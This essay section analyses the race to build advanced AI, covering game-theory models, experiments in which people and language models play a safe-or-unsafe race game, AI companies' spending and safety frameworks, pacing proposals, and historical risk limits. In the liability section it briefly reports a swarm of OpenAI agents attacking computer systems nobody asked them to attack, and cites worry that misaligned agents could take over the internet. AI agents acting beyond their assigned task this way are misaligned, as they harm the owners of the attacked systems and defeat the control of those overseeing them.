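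In all these models, the loss from catastrophe is multiplied by how much an actor's choice changes the probability of catastrophe. If restraint doesn't change that probability, the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. If restraint lowers it, a larger loss is a stronger reason for restraint. But restraint can also raise it by letting a more reckless rival go first, in which case a larger loss is a stronger reason to race.

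### When does one actor's restraint lower the risk?

Restraint may lower the risk because rivals respond to it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to slower and safer development causes its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

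Restraint also does more good if every new system adds risk. Tan assumes that only the first AGI matters. Suppose instead that two countries' systems each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both deploy, the total risk is 36%, so a country can prevent 16 points of risk by holding back even if its rival is certain to go ahead. With a prize of 3, an even chance of winning is worth 0.96 after allowing for the 36% risk. With D at 10, the extra risk lowers the expected payoff by 1.6, so holding back is better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* lists continued development by the loser as an omission from its model.

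The number of competitors matters too, but the models differ on how. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of those colleagues, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown limit. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. Neither model alone is a sound basis for a policy of merging or breaking up laboratories.

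In the 2026 model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. But according to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in some markets.

### Sharing the prize and paying for the risk

If the shared loss cancels, policy can change the parts of the payoffs that don't. Tan proposes two ways to do this.

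One is to share the prize. If the follower gets a share s of it, leading is better than following only when V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2s)p). With D at 10, a 40% share raises this threshold from 1.25 to 6.25. The two countries jointly gain from deployment only when the prize is at least 6.25, so they no longer rush to deploy at a joint loss. With D at 100, the required share is 49%, and it never exceeds half, however bad the catastrophe.

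Companies could share the prize through a "windfall clause", under which each agrees in advance to give away part of its profits if it wins. Such a clause seems less likely to bind a country that has just gained a decisive advantage over everyone who might enforce it.

The other remedy is liability, which charges the leader for a risk that it currently imposes on others for free. Because the follower doesn't pay, the charge doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment would make the leader take both countries' losses into account. When D is 10, the penalty would be 20, more than three times the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money for an extinction-level catastrophe or survive to collect it.

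Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty could then be much smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula applies it only in the 20% of cases in which the AI is unsafe. Losing a deposit of 4 for certain has the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 20. The scheme would depend on how well the certifier could recognize a safe system.

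Both remedies consider the interests of only two countries. Billions of people elsewhere would also suffer the catastrophe, although they might share in the benefits of safe AI. If their expected losses outweighed their expected gains, the threshold for deployment should be higher still.

Tan also considers whether inspections would help. If they show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can take its time. But if they show that the leader is about to succeed, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a share of the prize.

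Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race unless it led to measures like these. It could even increase the saviour premium by raising estimates of D. This view is too pessimistic if the countries are in a trust dilemma. If a disaster alarmed both governments, each would need less trust in the other before it could safely wait, and each would know that the other had been alarmed.

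### How people and language models play the race

Experiments can test some of these ideas about how rivals respond to risk and to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play in pairs as competing technology companies, and 340 of them finished. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points:

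| Own move | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

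The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum private risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they detected no difference. They also measured each person's appetite for risk with a separate gamble, and it didn't predict how they played. People did make more unsafe moves in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, so private risk had some effect.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe move. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, allowing for the player's own earlier choices and position in the race. This fits the idea that restraint can spread from one side to the other. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect, since each player's moves also depend on everything that happened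 before.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both sides had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

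Frequent unsafe play may also have been good strategy. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and scores 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright with 110.4 points and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of losing them, for an expected score of about 99. People who made such moves may have understood the rules rather than panicked about falling behind.

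In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk over whole games. The last row gives the prediction of a simple evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

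| Player | Unsafe moves at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models played more carefully as the risk grew, while the two GPT models hardly changed their play. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Neither the five models in the table nor people showed the collapse in unsafe play that the evolutionary model predicts at 90%.

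Unsafe play also rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the researchers told models that the executive they were playing was a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious person. In races with three to five players, adding competitors didn't steadily increase or decrease unsafe play.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main group, it recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. A company that asked such a model for advice on a real race might get a different answer if it reworded the question.

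Neither experiment tests whether a shared catastrophe cancels out, because only a winner in the game can suffer a setback, and the loser keeps every point they have earned. The game therefore resembles Tan's liability scheme more than extinction. The results give that scheme modest support, since people played more safely when the maximum chance of a setback rose from 10% to 60%. The players also couldn't talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, so they had few ways to build the trust that restraint requires.

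The stakes were also tiny. People could lose only their points from one online task, and the language models had nothing to lose. Heads of government might be far more careful with the survival of their countries, or they might feel far more pressure to win. A closer test would let the winner's setback wipe out both players' points and would vary how likely each player thought the other was to hold back.

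## How do AI companies limit the bet in practice?

Players in the race experiments could lose only points, whereas AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and several of their leaders think they are also putting everyone's lives at some risk. A company that believed the prize was unlimited would spend everything it had or could borrow for a slightly better chance of winning. No large AI company goes quite that far, although some bet more than their investors would like.

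### Spending more than they earn

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, as Chang reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). These four companies and Oracle have also committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, according to Bloomberg's tally of company filings. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026) reports that about $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Google's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year before. Meta's is over $800 billion, almost half of it rent on data centers whose leases haven't started yet, payable over as long as 30 years. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI data centers, such as spending on Meta's consumer hardware.

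Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In July 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet reported its first cash burn on record, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). Meta reported negative free cash flow in October, and its shares fell even though its earnings had looked strong at first glance, according to Phillips' *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow again until 2028.

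Because their free cash flow is negative, these companies can no longer pay for everything out of current earnings. How much they spend therefore depends partly on what lenders and shareholders will provide. Negative free cash flow is not a sign of fanaticism, since anyone who borrows to build something that will pay off later has it, including a railway company laying its first track.

On November 26, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total, and their debts and off-balance-sheet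 commitments exceed $4 trillion. Much of the borrowing goes through separate companies that exist only to own a project and that the technology companies support with leases and guarantees. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much a technology company would owe if AI revenue disappointed.

### Why not buy more computing power?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get if he expected that.

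Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. Two more years of the same growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But companies have to order data centers a year or two ahead. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic had ordered computing power costing $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 and its revenue fell short.

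| Growth in revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even in the second row, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Anthropic therefore planned to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power rather than trillions. In 2025, according to the news site The Decoder, he already wanted Anthropic to be able to pay for its computing power even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than about 90% of the possibilities. He has also complained that some rivals were "YOLOing", or spending without working out the risks (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

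Patel objected that more computing power would be well worth having if a competitor was buying it. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the chance of going bankrupt first outweighed it. He also said that each extra dollar of research spending improves a model less than the previous dollar did, and that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion worth of computing power by mid-2027.

This caution is sensible however large the prize is, because a bankrupt company can't win. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of winning with its present budget. A much bigger budget would raise that to 40% if the company stayed solvent, but would bring a 40% chance of bankruptcy. Its overall chance of winning would then be 0.6 × 40%, or 24%, so even a company that cared only about winning would keep the smaller budget.

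Patel also suggested that Amodei's spending would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied believing this and said he found it hard to see how the industry wouldn't reach trillions before 2030. He was confident about the technology but less sure how long customers would take to pay for it, and estimated one to five years after the country of geniuses arrives. For a company with fixed bills, a year's uncertainty about when revenue will arrive is enough to make the biggest purchase a bad bet.

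### A gambler who would keep going

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the opposite attitude to ruin. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it again and again, double or nothing. He said he would, provided that the new Earths added to the total value. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

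Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected number is above seven, and the chance of survival is below 1 in 10^29.

A person with logarithmic utility would refuse even the first round, because losing everything has a utility of minus infinity. Someone with bounded utility might still play. If their utility is x ÷ (x + 1,000), where x is the number of Earths, they would play until there were 32 Earths and then stop, although the chance of surviving that long is about 3%. A ceiling on utility prevents such gambling only if it is close enough to the utility of what people already have.

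FTX collapsed in November 2022, unable to return about $8 billion of its customers' money, much of which had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The collapse suggests what a company run by someone with almost no aversion to ruin might look like. It doesn't show that maximizing expected value is a mistake, since Bankman-Fried lied to customers and staked money that wasn't his.

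Amodei's refusal to risk bankruptcy doesn't prove that he would turn down Cowen's game. Every round of the game raises the expected payoff, whereas a trillion-dollar order would, by Amodei's account, lower Anthropic's expected payoff, so Bankman-Fried might have refused it too. To learn whether a company's leaders limit how much value they place on the prize, we would need to see them turn down a gamble that they thought raised the expected payoff.

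### Who pays when a bet fails?

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and can take a gamble with even odds. Success adds $150 billion to its value. Failure causes $1 trillion of damage, and the company goes bankrupt paying out everything it has.

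| | Success (50%) | Failure (50%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$150 billion | −$100 billion | +$25 billion |
| Everyone else | 0 | −$900 billion | −$450 billion |

The owners should take this gamble if they care only about their own money. Their losses are limited, which makes gambling more attractive, just as a lower bound on a utility function does. The effect is strongest in companies with little to lose, such as a startup running out of cash. A company worth $3 trillion would have to pay for all the damage itself, so its owners would turn the gamble down.

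Damage on this scale is plausible. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was responding to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but he thought more capable agents with similar faults could be catastrophic.

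Overbuilding could also harm people who own no shares. The Bank of England is concerned that losses on AI debt would spread through the financial system.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, but says liability "cannot do the job on its own". It works for damage that a company or its insurers could pay for. Once the damage exceeds what they could pay, a larger penalty makes no difference to the owners.

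Limited liability offers no protection from extinction, because shareholders would die along with everyone else. An executive who takes that risk seriously therefore has a personal reason to be careful. However, the executive's own life is only one of eight billion at stake, and they may gain far more than an average person if things go well.

### Safety thresholds and what rivals do

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and commit the developer to certain safeguards once a model crosses them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help people with basic training make known biological weapons. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could sustain AI progress at five times its 2024 speed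 for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had worked out what safeguards such a model would need.

A rule like this limits the bet because a bigger prize can't make up for a missing safeguard, whereas in an expected value calculation it could. But OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model crossed a threshold only if it would uniquely enable some catastrophe, so a model that added nothing to what rivals' models could already do might not cross it.

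Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, except in extreme emergencies. A 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Under the third version, from February 2026, if Anthropic is significantly ahead, it is to delay development and release as necessary until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.

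This change is defensible, since a pause does less good when a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system. But if every developer relaxes its rules when another does, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The new rule also doesn't require a company that has fallen behind to delay, even if its models are as dangerous as the leader's.

None of these frameworks states the highest probability of catastrophe the company would accept. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they can't tell whether the company would regard a remaining risk of 1% or 10% as contained.

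### Asking everyone to slow down

During 2026, companies and their employees increasingly asked for a slowdown that would also bind their rivals. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause advanced AI, including a way to verify that rivals had paused. The oracore.dev commentary *Anthropic is right* supports the idea and describes pausing alone as "a gift to the least cautious player in the market". That is too strong if rivals would slow down in response, but verification would help either way, because companies need less trust when they can see what the others are doing.

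In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are built. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate halt.

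Critics accused them of trying to capture regulators and of being naive about China. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), others pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. That would take collective action, since no single company can stop the others. Signing also requires very little sacrifice, so the statement is better evidence of what employees fear than of what their employers would give up.

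In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

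He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check that a company is keeping its promises but doesn't slow anything down by itself. Amodei noted that some forms of the second would be legally challenging without government support, since competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Within two days, the leaders of some other large AI companies had endorsed a slowdown, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

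### Six weeks or three days?

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws to slow the industry and announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

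Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

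*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial." He reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project instead estimated the effect on AI progress. Lifland reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the estimated effect was much smaller for the delay than for the waiting periods. The table gives the project's median estimates. Those for the waiting periods assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

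| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

A six-week delay slows progress by only two or three days because the company can still look for better algorithms and improve its existing models in the meantime. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model and keeps the best ones from being used to develop their successors. Lifland thinks the estimate for the delay is slightly too low and describes the other estimates as highly uncertain.

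Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A product released six weeks late may lose customers even if the company's research has hardly slowed. But if the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by only a few days, it can't also use up half of Anthropic's lead in the race to transformative AI. The sacrifice is mainly commercial, and investors didn't seem to mind it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its $81 billion stock market debut. But share prices were swinging widely at the time, so the rise may have had other causes.

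A few days could still be worth having. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, two and a half days lower it by about 0.014 percentage points. For eight billion people, that means more than a million fewer expected deaths. But this assumes that no other company reaches the same capabilities first.

What Anthropic achieves in the six weeks may matter more than how long they last. If it uses them to prevent a rival or a criminal group from stealing a dangerous model, the benefit could be large even though AI progress barely slows. Outsiders can't yet judge how useful the six weeks are. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs and given it a flattering name. Another replied that a false public claim would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. The evaluators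 inside the company could help answer such questions if they are free to publish what they find.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's legislative proposals but doubts they would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

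### What sets the limits?

Uncertainty and outside constraints adequately explain why AI companies limit their spending, without assuming a ceiling on the value of winning. Amodei is unsure when the revenue will arrive, suppliers can build only so many data centers, and lenders want their money back.

How much AI companies limit safety risks depends mostly on their rivals. Companies promise more caution when they are ahead or when everyone else accepts the same rules. Amodei calls a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. But he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. These sacrifices show that Anthropic wants more than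 profit, but a company with an unbounded desire for a safe victory would also make them if they raised its chance of winning safely.

Amodei's promise to stop has the same ambiguity. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If safe AI were impossible, even a fanatic would have no reason to continue, because nobody could win the prize, but a fanatic would keep going if the chance of success were merely small. Amodei hasn't said what Anthropic would do if it thought the chance was 10%, or 1%. We would learn much more about how he values the prize if he did.

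Nor can we infer his cutoff from his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", because he thinks Anthropic reduces the danger. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This is Tan's saviour premium, which doesn't depend on how much Anthropic values winning.

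Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic sets an example that competitors copy, partly because job candidates tell those competitors which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. But he concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. If the extra speed lowered everyone's chance of success by 20 points, Anthropic's 80% chance would fall to the 60% that the commenter expected without Anthropic.

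## How do governments limit the bet in practice?

Fear of bankruptcy limits what a company stakes on AI. Governments can tax, and they can borrow far more than a company can, so they need other limits. Their rules for small chances of enormous harm range from near-total prohibition to treating a 1% chance as a certainty.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments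 could rule this out.

Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later did the calculation in more detail. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot air would radiate away. The losses were always larger, even on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that nitrogen nuclei fuse very easily.

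The physicists' rule was to look for a physical reason why the disaster couldn't happen, and to assume the worst where they had no data. On that basis they tested the first bomb in July 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s physicists measured it with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that the nuclei fused even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

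In a better-known story, Compton set a numerical limit. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. According to her article, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives a different version, in which Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. Bethe is probably right that no such calculation existed, because showing that energy losses exceed gains at every temperature doesn't yield a probability. A figure like three in a million could only be a guess at the chance of a mistake in the physics.

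A rule limiting the risk to three in a million would have been very strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed around 30,000 people on an average day. Someone who counted only people then alive should have accepted the risk if the bomb would end the war six hours sooner.

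Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If the bomb raised the chance of victory by 10 percentage points, a limit of three in a million implies a rival-win value, w, of about 0.99997. That value makes sense for someone who cares mainly about future generations and expects Nazi rule to end one day. By the time of the test, though, Germany had surrendered.

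### The one percent doctrine

Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind said Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ..."

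Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and some policy would remove a 1% chance of it. Expected value justifies spending up to $10 billion on that policy, while Cheney's rule justifies up to $1 trillion. The rule also treats a 1% chance and a 90% chance alike, as if the loss were infinite. It is close to small-probability discounting in reverse, since it rounds small chances up to 100% instead of down to zero. But it isn't fanatical in the philosophers' sense, because it doesn't cover chances below 1%.

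It is hard to establish how much the remark influenced later policy. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* says it guided American policy for years and made suspicion alone a sufficient reason to act. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 follows similar logic. It states that the greater the threat, the more compelling the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where an enemy will attack (quoted in Stern and Wiener, *Precaution Against Terrorism*, 2006). The American and British governments then argued that Saddam Hussein had to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. They invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

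Stern and Wiener's main objection is that acting against one risk creates others, so a government needs to compare all of them. Cheney's rule makes this comparison impossible once the new risks also reach 1%, because it treats them all as certain. Applied to transformative AI, the rule would require the United States both to race and to stop if there is a 1% chance that China will gain a decisive advantage and a 1% chance that racing will cause a catastrophe.

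Officials avoid the contradiction by choosing which threats the rule covers. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, points out that the doctrine applied only to military, security and terrorist threats, and that the American government never applied it to climate change. Stern and Wiener add that the political right tends to favor precaution in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left tends to do the reverse. Officials may therefore demand much less evidence for the danger of a rival's victory, which looks like a security threat, than for the danger of losing control of AI, which looks more like an industrial accident.

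### Pricing lives and discounting the future

Most official safety decisions are more routine, and for these American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the Department of Transportation's figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

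At this rate, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $710,000 per person, which few people could pay. The method is meant for small risks and overstates what people can give up to avoid large ones.

The same method limits how much an agency will spend to remove a tiny risk. If the agency counts only people now alive, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $4.8 quadrillion, so it would pay at most $4.8 million, and never a trillion dollars, to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of them.

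Discounting does the same for the distant future. In 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%. A steady benefit that lasts forever is worth only 33 times one year's benefit at 3% and 14 times at 7%. The billion-year future in Bostrom's case for caution therefore adds almost nothing. But discounting limits the total only if benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate. An agency that expected AI to make benefits grow 10% a year forever would get an infinite total at either rate.

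### How much risk is tolerable?

Regulators of dangerous industries often limit the probability of harm directly. The best-known British limits come from the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The agency observed that hardly any large group of British workers accepted a risk of death at work above about 1 in 1,000 a year, and it made this the limit for workers. For members of the public near any large industrial plant, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, which was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear power stations, it adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year.

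A risk below the limit is tolerable, which means people put up with it for some benefit, but the operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. Once the risk falls below about 1 in a million a year, regulators stop asking for improvements.

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, keeps these limits for individuals and adds one for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The total chance of such accidents at a site should stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already face. For aircraft, the limit on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per hour of flying, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

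AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of human extinction is around 5%. The table shows how far that exceeds the British limits if the risk is spread evenly over a century or a decade.

| British standard | Yearly limit | 5% over a century | 5% over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 5 times the limit | 50 times |
| Accident killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 50 times | 500 times |
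| Individual risk too low to need further attention | 1 in 1 million | 500 times | 5,000 times |

Spreading the risk over a century is generous, because ONR tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on averaging a risk over a longer period. To stay within the limit for large accidents over a decade, the total risk from AI could be no more than 0.01%.

Even that limit is the same for an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills everybody. If regulators lowered it in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for human extinction would be one in 8 trillion a year. Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe, so the rule would forbid nearly everything. British regulators avoid this by looking at how an accident could happen. ONR expects operators to show that a large release of radiation is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely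 unlikely. The Los Alamos physicists tried to show much the same about igniting the air.

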